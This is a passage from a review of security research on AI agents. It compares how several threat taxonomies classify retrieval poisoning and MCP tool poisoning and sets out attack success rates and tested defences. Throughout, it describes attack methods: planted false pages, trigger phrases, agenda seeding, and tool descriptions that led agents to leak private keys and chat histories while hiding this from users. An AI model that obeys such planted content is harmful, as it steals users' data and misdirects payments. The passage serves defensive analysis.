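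Truong-Le and colleagues don't divide their classes into cognitive and operational. If they did, C3 and C8 would be mostly cognitive, because they corrupt what the agent believes or plans. C1 would be too, since 56 of its 57 attacks involve how the agent interprets its context or follows instructions. C6 is the clearest operational class, although only 14 of its 24 attacks involve generating or running code. C4, C5 and C7 are defined by how a compromise spreads, stays dormant or arrives, and could involve either kind of fault.

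C2 is the largest category and the hardest to classify as cognitive or operational. Its name refers to the action layer, and 52 of its 70 attacks aim at an unauthorised action. But 68 of the 70 involve how the agent discovers, selects or calls tools, and a misleading description works by affecting the agent's choice. Counting C2 as cognitive rather than operational raises the number of cognitive attacks from 102 of the 284 (36%) to 172 (61%).

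Attackers change an agent's goals or plans in more than the 11 attacks classed as C8. Ordinary hijacking through injected instructions goes in C1, even if the agent ends up pursuing the attacker's goal. Attacks that change goals through poisoned memory go in C3, and those that use a trigger go in C5. The attacks left in C8 include those where an attacker steers a legitimate task through steps that each look valid but together cause harm. OWASP's entry for goal hijacking is much broader and would include many of the C1 attacks.

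The literature search may also have contributed. The team used seven groups of search terms. These included dedicated terms for tools, memory, multiple agents, coding agents, backdoors and supply chains, but none for goals or planning. The general search could still find a paper on planning attacks, but there were fewer ways to find it.

Hossain and colleagues report a much higher proportion, with "brain" vulnerabilities in 35 of 85 papers (41%), but their category combines goal hijacking with backdoors, memory poisoning and manipulated reasoning. Adding C3 and C5 to C8 gives 64 attacks, or 23% of the total. The remaining difference is hard to interpret because one review counts papers and the other counts attacks.

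### Which safeguards researchers have tested

The review also lists 452 safeguards and 660 links between safeguards and attacks. The team recorded a link only if a source explicitly connected the two or tested the safeguard against the attack. Researchers had tested 278 of the links (42.1%), and the team rated them as follows.

| Rating | Meaning | Links |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | The safeguard addresses the core mechanism and few attacks still succeed | 32 |
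| Partial | It helps, but leaves important gaps or relies on restrictive assumptions | 107 |
| Limited | Protection is weak, indirect or easily broken | 139 |

The other 382 links are untested, so those safeguards may still work. Even a strong rating applies only under the conditions of the original experiment.

The low share of strong ratings may partly reflect who ran the tests. Researchers presenting a new attack have a reason to show that existing defences don't stop it. The BadAgent paper, for example, reports that its backdoor survived retraining the model on clean data. Researchers proposing a defence have the opposite incentive, and the review doesn't compare the ratings from the two groups.

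Of the safeguards, 247 prevent attacks, 141 detect them and 48 contain them. Only 14 repair a compromised system, and two support recovery after an incident. This gap is serious for delayed attacks, because a company that blocks the customer's next receipt still has the false rule in its agent's memory.

The review doesn't break down the ratings by attack class, so readers can't tell from them whether defences work better against execution faults than against reasoning faults. Its diagram of defences links attack classes to several families of safeguards, and some families apply to more than one class. To choose among them, a defender needs to know which component each safeguard protects. Of the fields describing safeguards, this was the one on which the two coders agreed least.

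## Retrieval poisoning classified under each scheme

The supplier's false refund page is a case of retrieval poisoning. Some schemes would classify it differently if the attacker hid an instruction in the page instead of stating a false rule, or wrote the page so that only certain questions retrieved it. The classification matters because it points to a defence, and researchers have tested several of these defences.

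### How a planted text reaches the model

Many agents search documents by embedding similarity. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The search software computes embeddings for all the documents in advance, and one for each question as it arrives. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, write the score of a document T for a question Q as:

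S(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T))

Here f_Q and f_T compute the embeddings, and Sim measures how close they are, for example with a dot product. The software then gives the model the k documents with the highest scores.

Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the weakness. Suppose a question about a refund for a food mixer has the embedding (0.8, 0.6). The company's real policy is at (0.6, 0.8), so its score is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. The supplier's page, which mentions food mixers by name, is at (0.7, 0.7) and scores 0.98. The supplier's page outranks the real policy because its wording is closer to the question, and the score doesn't depend on who wrote a page or whether it's true.

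A planted text has to rank among the top k documents for the question (the retrieval condition) and lead the model to give the attacker's answer once the text is in its context (the generation condition). These conditions can conflict. A text that merely repeats the question is easy to retrieve but contains no false answer, while a persuasive false passage may not resemble the question closely enough to be retrieved. Zou and colleagues therefore build each text from two parts, one for each condition.

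A comparison with other attacks shows that both conditions are necessary. The results below are for 100 factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset, with five planted texts per question and k set to 5.

| What the attacker plants | Share of retrieved texts that were planted | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| Meaningless text optimised for retrieval | 99% | 1% |
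| Text optimised only to control the model | 0% | 2% |
| An instruction to give the false answer | 73% | 62% |
| A false passage | 48% | 69% |
| A false passage with the question added | 96% | 97% |

False passages succeeded more often than instructions, even though the search returned fewer of them. On a second dataset, where the search returned almost all the planted texts of both kinds, false passages succeeded for every question and instructions for 93%. False passages can mislead a model without it mistaking data for an instruction, because it is designed to answer from retrieved text.

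### PoisonedRAG and AgentPoison

PoisonedRAG was an early demonstration of this attack on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the practice of adding search results to a model's context. Zou and colleagues tested it on three document collections, each containing 2.7 million to 8.8 million texts. For each question, they planted five texts, or about one in 536,000 in the smallest collection. The attack succeeded for 88% to 99% of questions across eight models, including GPT-4 and PaLM 2.

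The attack is less surprising than that tiny share suggests, because planted texts compete only with the best genuine matches for a question. Adding a million pages about other subjects gives no protection. The attacker also planted as many texts as the search returned. On average, 4.8 of the five texts the model read on Natural Questions came from the attacker, which left almost nothing to contradict them. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether a model can recognise one false page among four true ones.

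*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) addresses this with CorruptRAG, an attack that plants only one text per question and outperformed earlier attacks on several datasets. Using a single text is closer to the refund case, where a single supplier's page competes with the company's real policy.

AgentPoison, which Zhaorun Chen and others presented in 2024, adds a trigger. The attacker optimises a short phrase so that any question containing it has an embedding close to those of the planted entries. Ordinary questions don't retrieve those entries, so the agent behaves normally in routine tests. Chu reports a success rate above 80% with less than 0.1% of the collection poisoned. The attacker needs a way to get the trigger into a question, which is easy in the refund example because the supplier's accomplice writes the customer's message.

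### Poisoning through ordinary use and open searches

In both of these attacks, someone adds text directly to a collection. In MINJA, from 2025, the attacker only sends queries like any other user, and the agent itself writes the malicious records to its memory. Chu gives an injection success rate of 98.2%, which measures how often the records got into memory, not how often the agent later acted on them.

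Retrieval poisoning is harder on the open web, because attackers rarely know what an agent will search for. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews attacks on agents that run many web searches and write a report with citations. In one attack, WARP, the attacker edits about 13 words on a forum or similar page that agents already visit often. The page already ranks high in search results, so the attacker doesn't have to raise its ranking. In simulations, agents retrieved the edited page in 57% to 76% of runs and cited it in 38% to 51% of reports.

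Luo and colleagues also tested a new attack, agenda seeding, which affects what the agent decides to search for. They invented five products in each of 20 real categories, such as portable power stations. In each category, one product was clearly the best, and the attacker wanted the agent to recommend the third-best. Each category had 18 harmless web pages, or six in a sparser version, and the attacker could add three more.

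The first of these was a buying guide that agreed with the mainstream view but introduced a made-up measure of quality, which it said most reviews overlook. It didn't mention the attacker's product. The other two pages discussed the measure and reported that the attacker's product did very well on it. None of the three contained instructions for an AI. An agent that read the guide often searched for the new measure, found the attacker's other pages and used them in its ranking.

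| Attacker's three pages | Attacker's product ranked first, 18 harmless pages | Attacker's product ranked first, 6 harmless pages |
|---|---|---|
| Promote the product directly | 0% | 6% |
| Promote it and add an instruction to AI assistants | 5% | 1% |
| Agenda seeding | 16% | 28% |

Without an attack, the agents always chose the best product. They read and cited the promotional pages in nearly every run, but the other sources contradicted those pages. No other source mentioned the invented measure, so none contradicted it.

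The influence on later searches explains only part of the attack's success. Agents searched for the invented measure in 72% of runs with 18 harmless pages and 88% with six. But with six, 82% of runs had already found the attacker's pages about the measure in the first round of searching. When two of the models were allowed only one round, the attack still succeeded in 6.2% of runs, compared with 12.5% for three rounds. Getting a new criterion into the evidence seems to matter most, and further searches make that more likely.

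The success rate also differed between models. With six harmless pages, it was 47.5% for Qwen3.8-Flash and 7.5% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek's reports all mentioned the invented measure, but it seldom determined the ranking. These rates may not carry over to commercial products, since the test used a small artificial collection, a simple agent, models with their thinking mode switched off, and a search engine that matched keywords instead of embeddings. The attack's success with keyword search does show that poisoning doesn't depend on one method of retrieval.

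### From upload to payment

In the refund example, the false page crosses several of the seven trust boundaries before the company loses money.

| Step | Boundary | Does something gain unwarranted authority? |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier uploads the page | None of the seven | Not yet, since the company lets suppliers add pages |
| The accomplice asks for a refund on the ten-month-old mixer | 1. User and agent | No, because anyone may ask |
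| The search returns the page, and the assistant takes the one-year window as company policy | 2. Content and agent | Yes, a supplier's text becomes a company rule |
| The software turns the assistant's refund call into an operation | 3. Planning and execution | Yes, the false rule now directs the assistant's power to pay |
| The payment tool accepts the call | 4. Agent and tool | Yes, the tool doesn't check the order date |
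| The program uses the company's payment key | 5. Runtime and host | Nothing new, since the program always has the key |
| The assistant saves the one-year window as a note | 6. Memory and future sessions | Yes, a supplier's claim becomes the assistant's own knowledge |

The first violation is at boundary 2, because the page has no effect until a search returns it. A place in the policy store is arguably already a form of trust, but none of the seven boundaries covers the upload. Boundary 7 is the closest, but it concerns third-party tools, plug-ins and servers, not documents.

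The attack's cause is cognitive because it gives the assistant a false belief. PoisonedRAG shows that this requires no dangerous tool, since its planted texts changed only answers. The harm is operational because the company loses money only when the assistant uses a tool to act on the belief. The search software may be partly responsible for the belief if it presents the supplier's page as company policy.

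Saving the note makes the damage harder to undo. Chu points out that agents often compress recent experience into long-term summaries, and that false premises can enter this way. "This mixer was refunded after ten months" could become "refunds are available for a year", with no link to the original page.

A MINJA-style attack would lead to the same payment by a different route. The attacker would enter at boundary 1 as an ordinary customer, and the first violation would come at boundary 6, when the agent later trusts a record the customer caused it to write. Restricting who can edit the policy store wouldn't help. Most of the schemes still give both attacks the same label.

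### Three planted pages under six schemes

Suppose the supplier can choose between three pages. The first states that customers have a year to claim a refund. The second gives the correct 30 days but contains hidden text telling the assistant to approve the accomplice's claim. The third also states the one-year rule, but the search returns it only if the customer's message contains an unusual phrase. The table below applies each scheme's definitions to these pages.

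| Scheme | What decides the label | False fact | Hidden instruction | Trigger-dependent entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATFAA | Where the falsehood is stored, or how the attack redirects reasoning | T3, possibly T1 | T1, possibly T4 | T3, possibly T1 |
| AgentFence | The name of the class, as few have definitions | A6 | A2 or A6 | A6 |
| OWASP agentic Top 10 | Whether planted content distorts later reasoning or redirects the goal | ASI06 | ASI01 or ASI06 | ASI06 |
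| Layered model | What the system wrongly trusts | Memory layer | Tool layer, or memory layer | Memory layer |
| Four-part record | Every label that applies | Knowledge, reasoning and action surfaces | The same surfaces, plus a failure of goal integrity | Same as the false fact |
| Eight-class review | Whether the attack needs the poisoned store | C3 | C1 | C3, possibly C5 |

The false fact is the easiest to classify because every scheme has a suitable category for it, and only ATFAA has a serious alternative. *Securing Agentic AI* (Narajala and Narayan, 2025) lists poisoned RAG data under both T3 (knowledge and memory poisoning) and T1 (reasoning path hijacking). T3 fits better because the paper's example of it, a false exception to a security rule, is almost the same as the refund case.

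AgentFence has a class named after retrieval poisoning, A6, and attacks in that class broke agents in 47% of runs on average. In OWASP's scheme, retrieval poisoning fits ASI06, though someone who classifies incidents by what the agent did could choose ASI02, tool misuse.

The schemes disagree much more about the hidden instruction. Under the rules of Truong-Le and colleagues, the page is C1, prompt injection, because the document store only delivers the instruction, which an email could also have done. Chu's model gives a less definite answer. The page comes from a document collection, which suggests the memory layer, but the assistant receives it as search tool output, and Chu assigns instructions found in tool outputs to the tool layer.

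In ATFAA, the hidden instruction fits T1 better than T3, because an instruction isn't false information. It could also fit T4, unauthorised action, if approving the claim exceeds the assistant's intended permissions. AgentFence separates A2 from A6 but doesn't say which applies to an instruction in a retrieved document.

Most schemes record little about triggers, as the third page shows. Truong-Le and colleagues classify AgentPoison as C3 and explain why it isn't C1. They don't explain why it isn't C5, the class for planted backdoors that respond to a trigger, although Chu calls AgentPoison a backdoor attack. C3 is defensible because a company could remove the threat by cleaning its document store, without replacing the model. But C5 also covers backdoors outside the model's weights, such as in workflows and policies, so two careful coders could easily classify the attack differently.

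Chu's time classes also leave the classification unclear. The class for dormant backdoors covers only those the attacker planted in the model's weights or training data, so a trigger in a document doesn't qualify. The false fact is hard to place too, because its harm may come weeks after the supplier uploads the page but within seconds of the search returning it. Its class depends on which event counts as the start of the attack. Chu describes RAG poisoning as moving from the instantaneous class to the cross-session one, but reserves the cross-session class for attacks that write to memory. The saved refund note clearly qualifies, but the page itself may not.

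The four-part record gives the first and third pages the same description because it has no field for what activates an attack. Defenders need to know the difference, since asking the refund assistant a few ordinary questions would probably reveal the first page but not the third.

Agenda seeding is harder to classify than any of the three. Like the false fact, it plants a misleading claim, but the claim is about which criterion matters. In AgentFence, it could be classified as A7, web search result poisoning, or as A5, planning manipulation. In the eight-class review, C3 fits because the attack needs its planted pages, while C8 covers manipulated planning. The single-round result is slight evidence for C3, since the attack sometimes worked when the agent could not plan another search.

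### What the labels suggest and what tests show

If a team labels all poisoned documents as prompt injection, it may buy a detector that looks for instructions and therefore catches only one of the three refund pages. Luo and colleagues tested such a detector, a model that checked each page for text meant to command an AI. It caught every page with an injected instruction and blocked no harmless ones. It had no effect on agenda seeding, because there were no instructions to find. It would miss the supplier's false fact for the same reason.

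Labels based on memory or retrieval suggest checking the stored content. The simplest defenses are to check for odd wording and to rephrase the question so that it no longer matches the planted text. Truong-Le and colleagues rate both as limited protection against AgentPoison. Zou and colleagues also found rephrasing and a check for unnatural text insufficient against PoisonedRAG. A false refund policy can be worded naturally, and a rephrased question about refunds can still retrieve it.

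Another approach compares several sources. A-MemGuard requires agreement between sources before an agent updates its memory. According to Chu, it stopped more than 95% of attacks and reduced throughput by about 15%. RobustRAG has the model answer from each retrieved text separately and then combines the answers. It can guarantee a correct result if the number of poisoned texts stays below a limit. The PoisonedRAG attack supplied nearly all the texts the model read, so a majority vote would favour the attacker. Another study in Luo and colleagues' review found that agents became worse at recognising suspicious evidence when several poisoned pages supported one another.

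Four defences against agenda seeding show how hard it is to judge evidence on the open web. The results combine Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

| Defence | Attacker's product ranked first | Best product ranked first, with no attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 100% |
| Detect instructions in pages | 20.0% | 100% |
| Discard searches that stray from the original question | 20.0% | 100% |
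| Tell the agent to cross-check its sources | 8.8% | 86.2% |
| Mark evidence that traces back to a single site | 15.0% | 100% |

Cross-checking reduced attack success most, but largely because the agent more often declined to recommend anything. During attacks, the agent chose the best product less often with this defence (66.2%) than without it (73.1%). Marking single-site evidence, a form of provenance tracking, did not harm normal results but helped only a little. When the attacker mentioned the invented measure on a second site, the benefit almost disappeared, with attack success falling only from 18.8% to 17.5%.

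Provenance may still work at the kitchen company despite these weak results. A defence on the open web has to guess whether two sites are independent, but the company knows which employees may write refund policy. Retrieving only their pages should keep out all three of the supplier's, as long as the employees' accounts are secure and they don't copy text from suppliers. It wouldn't stop a customer from planting a record in the assistant's memory, so notes need to record whose words they came from. Integrity verification, ATFAA's defence for T3, would accept the supplier's page because nobody has altered it since the upload.

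None of the cognitive labels points to the payment tool, where the company loses money. Truong-Le and colleagues note that approval steps limit the damage but don't keep poisoned content out of an agent's context. They also warn that an agent can undermine approval by giving a misleading reason. A manager who sees "refund approved under the one-year policy" might well accept it. If the request also shows the order date and the real 30-day limit, the manager is more likely to notice the problem.

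A fixed rule in the payment tool is stronger still, because it compares two dates and doesn't use the false page. The experiments described here didn't test such a rule, since they measured answers, recommendations and stored records, not payments. The company can test the rule with a few late claims, without knowing how an attacker might mislead the assistant. The rule would also catch the assistant's mistake whichever of the three pages the supplier chose.

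This defence works only where the company can define a correct action in advance. A research agent that recommends a power station has no equivalent of the 30-day limit. Its recommendation is the harmful output, and checking it would mean repeating much of the research.

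## Tool poisoning classified under each scheme

In tool poisoning, an attacker who controls a tool's description uses it to change what the refund assistant does. The assistant receives the description as soon as it connects to the server that offers the tool, before any customer has asked for anything, so the attack can work even if the assistant never uses the tool. A false page, by contrast, misleads the assistant only if a search returns it. People also use the name "tool poisoning" for several other attacks, including some that don't affect the model's reasoning at all.

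### How tool metadata reaches the model

MCP connects a host, which is the program that runs the agent, to servers that offer tools. When the host connects to a server, it requests a list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, plain-language description and parameter schema, which lists the tool's inputs and their types. The courier's connector, for example, might offer a tool named "track_parcel", with a description of how it returns a parcel's latest location and a schema that lists a parcel number as the input. The host loads this metadata into the model's context before the user makes a request (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025, in *MCPTox*, a benchmark for tool poisoning). The server runs a tool's code only when the model calls that tool.

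The model needs the descriptions to choose a tool and fill in its inputs, so it can't ignore them. It also usually receives the description of every connected tool each time it runs. If the courier's description mentions refunds, the assistant reads that text while deciding on a refund, even if nobody has asked about a parcel. An attacker can also use the schema to collect data by adding an unnecessary input. The model fills it in, and the host sends the contents to the attacker's server.

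### The Invariant Labs demonstrations

Invariant Labs, a company that sells security software for agents, introduced the term "tool poisoning attack" on April 1, 2025. Its *MCP Security Notification* (2025) describes two experiments on Cursor, a coding assistant. In the first, a server offered a tool for adding two numbers. The tool's description also contained instructions for the agent to read a settings file and the user's private key, pass them to the tool in an extra input, and not mention this to the user. Cursor followed these instructions. It asked the user to approve the call, but the approval box didn't show the full input, so the user couldn't see the key.

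In the second experiment, Cursor was also connected to a trusted server for sending email. The adding tool's description claimed that, for technical reasons, all email had to go to a particular address. Cursor then sent the user's email to that address, even when the user had specified a different recipient. The attacker's tool didn't have to run, because its description changed how Cursor used the trusted email tool. Invariant Labs calls this shadowing.

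Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), published six days later, describes an attack in which a tool's description changes after the user has approved the tool. Invariant Labs calls this a "rug pull". The server first offered a harmless tool that returned a fact of the day, and the user approved it. The second time the server started, it supplied a different description, which led the agent to send the user's chat history to the attacker through WhatsApp. The approval box seemed to contain only a short greeting because the rest of the message was out of sight to the right.

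Two days later, the company added to the post an attack that needed no malicious server. The attacker sent the user a WhatsApp message containing instructions, and the agent read it when listing recent chats and leaked the user's contacts. The text from the earlier tool description didn't work here until the researchers disguised it to match the data around it.

These are individual demonstrations without success rates, from a company that had a product to sell. They are good evidence that the attacks were possible, but not of how often they would succeed.

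### Five attacks with one name

The demonstrations cover four of the five attacks that people commonly call tool poisoning. The fifth is malicious code.

| Case | In the refund assistant | Must the poisoned tool run? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hostile description | The tracking tool's description tells the assistant to include the customer's recent orders in each tracking request | Sometimes |
| 2. Description that alters another tool's use | The tracking tool's description says that refunds must go to a new account | No |
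| 3. Description changed after approval | The description is harmless when the company approves it and hostile a month later | Depends on the new text |
| 4. Hostile tool result | The tracking result contains an instruction to approve a refund | Yes, though the tool itself may be honest |
| 5. Malicious code in the tool | The connector returns correct locations and secretly copies every customer's address | Yes |

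The cases can overlap. A changed description differs from the first two cases only in its timing, and the WhatsApp attack both changed a description after approval and manipulated the use of another tool. In an example from Willison, a hostile description gets the model to hand over a private file, and the tool's hostile code then sends the file to an outside server.

*MCP-38* (2026), a taxonomy of threats to MCP systems, groups hidden instructions with descriptions that merely promote a tool over its rivals under one entry. *MCP-ITP* (2026) distinguishes poisoned tools that do harm when the agent calls them from those that work through their descriptions alone.

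### How often poisoned descriptions work

Three experiments have measured attacks through tool metadata, but they define success differently.

| | MCPTox | When the Manual Lies | ToolTweak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers | 32 poisoned tools, alongside legitimate servers | 50 real online services, five for each of ten tasks |
| Models | 20 model settings | 8 models | 6 models |
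| What counts as success | The agent calls a legitimate tool to carry out the malicious action | The malicious effect appears in a test environment | The agent chooses the attacker's tool |
| Result | 5.1% to 72.8%, with an average of 36.5% | 72.3% to 99.7% | From about 20% to between 34.0% and 81.6% |

MCPTox (Wang et al., AAAI 2026) uses a poisoned tool that does nothing itself. It puts the tool's description into the model's instructions alongside a real server's tools, gives the model an ordinary request and records which calls the model makes. It does not record the effects of those calls, so "real servers" here means realistic lists of tools.

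Attacks that altered one input of a legitimate call, such as an email's recipient, succeeded most often, in 46.7% of cases. Descriptions that imitated a useful tool but contained instructions to do something else succeeded in 36.7%, and those disguised as a background rule, such as a security check before any file operation, succeeded in 26.7%. Altering an input may work best because the agent still makes the call the user wanted.

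The models seldom recognised the attacks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at less than 3%. In 18.9% of the failed attacks, the agent called the poisoned tool itself. Wang and colleagues count these attacks as failures because the call would be easier to notice, although running a stranger's tool could be just as harmful. Their success rates therefore leave out some dangerous behaviour. The paper also reports 1,348 test cases in the benchmark, but the three types add up to 1,497.

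Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When the Manual Lies*, ran each attack in an isolated sandbox and checked whether it had actually created a file, sent data or caused some other harm. Their attacks succeeded 89.3% of the time against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 34.3% in MCPTox, and 84.8% of the time against DeepSeek V3, compared with 56.5%. Some of the gap probably arises because MCPTox requires a different tool to carry out the attack.

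However, the exact figures from Liu and colleagues need caution. They divide the attacks into those using a new tool and those using an existing, trusted one. Each model's overall rate should fall between its rates for these two groups, but DeepSeek V3's overall rate of 84.8% is below both (93.8% and 99.7%), and Qwen3 32B's 72.3% is above both (56.3% and 68.8%). The reported number of runs is also inconsistent with the rates. A category needs at least 40 runs to produce a rate that rounds to 98%, and five of the six categories have such a rate, which would require at least 200 runs, but the paper reports only 160 per model.

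On average, attacks through trusted tools succeeded in 95.2% of cases, and attacks through new tools in 82.8%. Liu and colleagues suggest that agents examine familiar tools less carefully, much as people do. But they reset the sandbox before each test, so the agents had no experience with any particular tool. The two types of attack also used different excuses for the malicious step, such as routine maintenance for trusted tools, and this wording could explain the gap.

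Both papers conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. The best evidence is a comparison of four Qwen3 models in MCPTox, where attacks succeeded in about 45% of cases with reasoning mode on and 15% with it off. The evidence on size is weaker because, with reasoning on, the 14-billion-parameter model was less vulnerable than the 8-billion one, and the 235-billion model was less vulnerable than the 32-billion one.

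*ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025) studies a milder attack, in which a provider tries to get agents to choose its tool over equally good competitors. A language model rewrites the tool's name and description for up to ten rounds, using the agent's selection rate as feedback. With five suitable tools per task, an agent with no preference would send each about 20% of the requests. ToolTweak raised the rewritten tool's share to 81.6% for DeepSeek's model and 34.0% for Llama 3.1.

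A fixed advertisement did better than ToolTweak on five of the six models. It described the tool as the most effective one available and trusted by many people. Grok 3 Mini chose the tool 89.5% of the time with the advertisement, compared with 50.7% under ToolTweak. Neither method has to harm the user, but an attacker could combine them with malicious code to get more agents to run it. *MCPXKIT* (2025) found a similar reliance on descriptions. More than 80% of attempts succeeded when attackers wrote in a description that the original tool was out of date and the agent should use theirs.

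All the models in these three experiments date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better.

### Reports from live systems

Microsoft (2026) says it has observed these techniques in 2026 against a growing range of companies' agents. It doesn't say how many attacks there were, how many succeeded or whom they affected. The Hacker News (2026) notes that Microsoft's main example, an invoice assistant, illustrates the pattern and is not a report about a named victim.

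In the example, a finance team connects an agent to its supplier records, its email and a third-party service that checks bank details. The service's owner approves it without a security review. Later, a developer changes the service's description to require a summary of the last 30 unpaid invoices with each request, supposedly to detect fraud. The host accepts the new description automatically. When an analyst asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent gathers the invoices and sends them to the service, which returns a believable answer and passes the data to the attacker.

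This scenario combines at least three of the five cases. The description is hostile, it changed after approval, and the code behind the service helps steal the data. The attack also gets the agent to use another tool to collect the invoices.

Microsoft also counts 99 entries for MCP-related products in 2025 in the CVE catalogue, a public list of software flaws. This count is poor evidence about hostile descriptions because the catalogue mainly records flaws in code. For example, CVE-2025-6514 is a flaw in the program mcp-remote that lets a malicious server run any command on the user's computer without manipulating a model's output. *MCPSecBench* (2025) includes this flaw among its tests.

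The clearest case from a live system is still the Postmark email connector, which contained malicious code and not a hostile description.

### The five cases under eight schemes

The table applies each scheme's definitions to the five cases. "Runtime audit" is Zhang and colleagues' classification of faults in OpenClaw, and CIA+TA is Aydin's scheme for reasoning vulnerabilities.

| Scheme | What decides the label | 1. Hostile description | 2. Alters another tool's use | 3. Changed after approval | 4. Hostile result | 5. Malicious code |
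|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATFAA | How the attack redirects reasoning, or whether the agent exceeds its intended permissions | Closest: T1 or T4 | Closest: T1 or T4 | Closest: T1 or T4 | T1 or T4 | No match |
| CIA+TA | Which reasoning failure results | Source interference | Source interference | Source interference | Source interference | Outside the scheme |
| Runtime audit | The first missing check, in a fixed order | Prompt handling | Prompt handling | Prompt handling | Prompt handling | Tool and skill execution |
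| AgentFence | The class's name and the inputs an attacker may use | Outside the scheme, closest to A4 | Outside the scheme, closest to A4 | Outside the scheme, closest to A4 | A2 | Outside the scheme |
| OWASP agentic Top 10 | Who supplied the component, or what the agent then does | ASI04 or ASI02 | ASI04 or ASI02 | ASI04 or ASI02 | ASI01, ASI02 or ASI04 | ASI04 |
| Layered model | What the system wrongly trusts | Ecosystem | Ecosystem, possibly tool | Ecosystem | Tool | Ecosystem |
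| Four-part record | Every label that applies | Reasoning and action surfaces | Same as case 1 | Same as case 1 | Same as case 1 | Action surface |
| Eight-class review | The mechanism the attack depends on | C2 | C2 | C2 | C1 | C7, possibly C2 |

ATFAA has no threat for a hostile tool. A poisoned description can hijack the agent's reasoning (T1) or lead to an unauthorised action (T4), but a team wouldn't know from either label to inspect the connector. Malicious code in the tool fits these labels even less well, because the assistant does what the company wants when it asks the courier where a parcel is, and the theft happens in the courier's software.

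AgentFence's attacker can't alter tool descriptions, so its break rates don't cover the first three cases, even though its class for tool-use hijacking, A4, sounds suitable.

Chu places MCP tool poisoning in the ecosystem layer because the company has wrongly assumed that an installed tool is benign. Chu places instructions in a tool's output in the tool layer. However, a tool description that redirects the assistant's refunds also affects a tool call, so a strict coder who followed Chu's test questions could choose the tool layer. The recommended controls would change from signatures and inventories of installed components to output filters and narrower permissions.

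In the eight-class review, Truong-Le and colleagues use C2 only when the tool's interface is decisive to the attack. They classify the attack in *When the Manual Lies* as C2 because it works by manipulating the tool's description. If the same instruction arrived in a parcel-tracking result, it would be C1 (prompt injection), because the tool would only have delivered it.

Experiments give some support for separating attacks in tool descriptions from attacks in tool results. Wang and colleagues took attack texts from InjecAgent, a benchmark that hides instructions in tool results, and moved them into tool descriptions. Against Qwen3-8b with reasoning on, these texts succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for texts written as descriptions. Invariant Labs tried the reverse, and its tool description failed as a WhatsApp message until the researchers adapted it.

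Wang and colleagues think a tool result has more influence than a tool description because it is the newest text in the context. Invariant Labs suspects the description has more influence, because training may teach models to give tool results less authority. The wording could also account for much of the difference. The transplanted texts stated a malicious action but not when or why to perform it, whereas MCPTox's own descriptions included all three. A fair test would use equally suitable texts in both positions.

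C2 can also overlap with other classes in the review. A hostile tool description may come in a package the company installed, which suggests C7, the supply-chain class. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) describes a tool description that does nothing until the user types a common phrase such as "thank you", then has the agent send the attacker the whole conversation. This attack fits both C2 and C5, the review's backdoor class, because C5 includes triggers hidden in tools.

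The four-part record in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* has no field for timing, so a tool description that was malicious from the start is recorded the same way as one that became malicious after approval. A careful initial review could catch only the first.

### Deceived agents and compromised software

A hostile tool description acts on the agent's reasoning. The tool's code may have no faults, and the attack would fail if the model ignored the extra instruction in the description. In the refund assistant, the evidence would be a change in the model's behaviour, such as including a customer's order history in a request that needs only a parcel number.

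Malicious code in a tool is an ordinary software compromise that could also happen in a warehouse program without AI. As in the Postmark incident, the agent's plan is unaffected, so a better model wouldn't help. An investigator would have to read the connector's code or check where it sends data.

"Tool poisoning" therefore covers both cognitive and operational vulnerabilities. OWASP's ASI04 also covers both, and Microsoft assigns its invoice example to both ASI04 and ASI02. The two narrowest schemes separate the two kinds of vulnerability most clearly. Aydin's scheme covers the first four cases but not the fifth, and the runtime audit puts the fifth in a different category from the rest.

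Even the hostile tool description can involve an operational fault as well as a cognitive one. If the host places an outsider's text among the company's own instructions, the software gives that text too much authority before the model reads it, which is an operational fault by the test used for OpenClaw's prompt-handling flaws. The same may be true of a hostile tool result, depending on whether the host marks results as untrusted.

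The trust boundaries also differ. A hostile tool description first gains undue authority at the supply-chain boundary, when the company accepts the tool, whereas a hostile result first gains it at the boundary between content and agent. Malicious code may also cross the boundary between runtime and host if it runs on the company's computers.

### Defences against each case

| Defence | Where it helps most | Measured result |
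|---|---|---|
| Filtering descriptions for hostile text | Cases 1 and 2, and case 3 if repeated after each change | Attack success fell from 99.7% to 84.4% on GPT-4o and rose from 98.0% to 99.8% on Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Rewriting descriptions in neutral language | Tools that promote themselves | Selection under ToolTweak fell from 34–82% to 27–63% |
| Pinning versions | Case 3 | Not tested in these experiments |
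| Limiting permissions and checking calls | Harmful actions by the agent, in cases 1 to 4 | Not tested in these experiments |
| Sandboxing the tool | Case 5, if the code runs locally | Not tested in these experiments |

Reviewing metadata is the most direct response to a hostile description. Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025) announced a scanner for this purpose ten days after the first demonstration. Reviewers need to see the raw text, because the on-screen summary may omit most of it and, as *MCP-38* warns, attackers can use invisible characters.

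Filters based on LlamaGuard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, did badly in the test by Liu and colleagues. They suggest that the filters failed because the tool descriptions presented each malicious action as necessary for the tool to work. They also argue that filters can be counterproductive, but the rise on Gemini was about three of 160 runs and could easily be chance.

Sneh and colleagues had a model rewrite every tool description in objective language. This cut the fixed advertisement's success on Grok 3 Mini from 89.4% to 22.7%, but under ToolTweak, GPT-OSS still chose the attacker's tool 63.3% of the time. The defence leaves the tool's name unchanged, and names can strongly affect selection. In one test, two otherwise identical tools whose names differed only by a final "1" or "2" had very different selection rates. The experiment didn't include hidden instructions,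 which an accurate rewrite might preserve.

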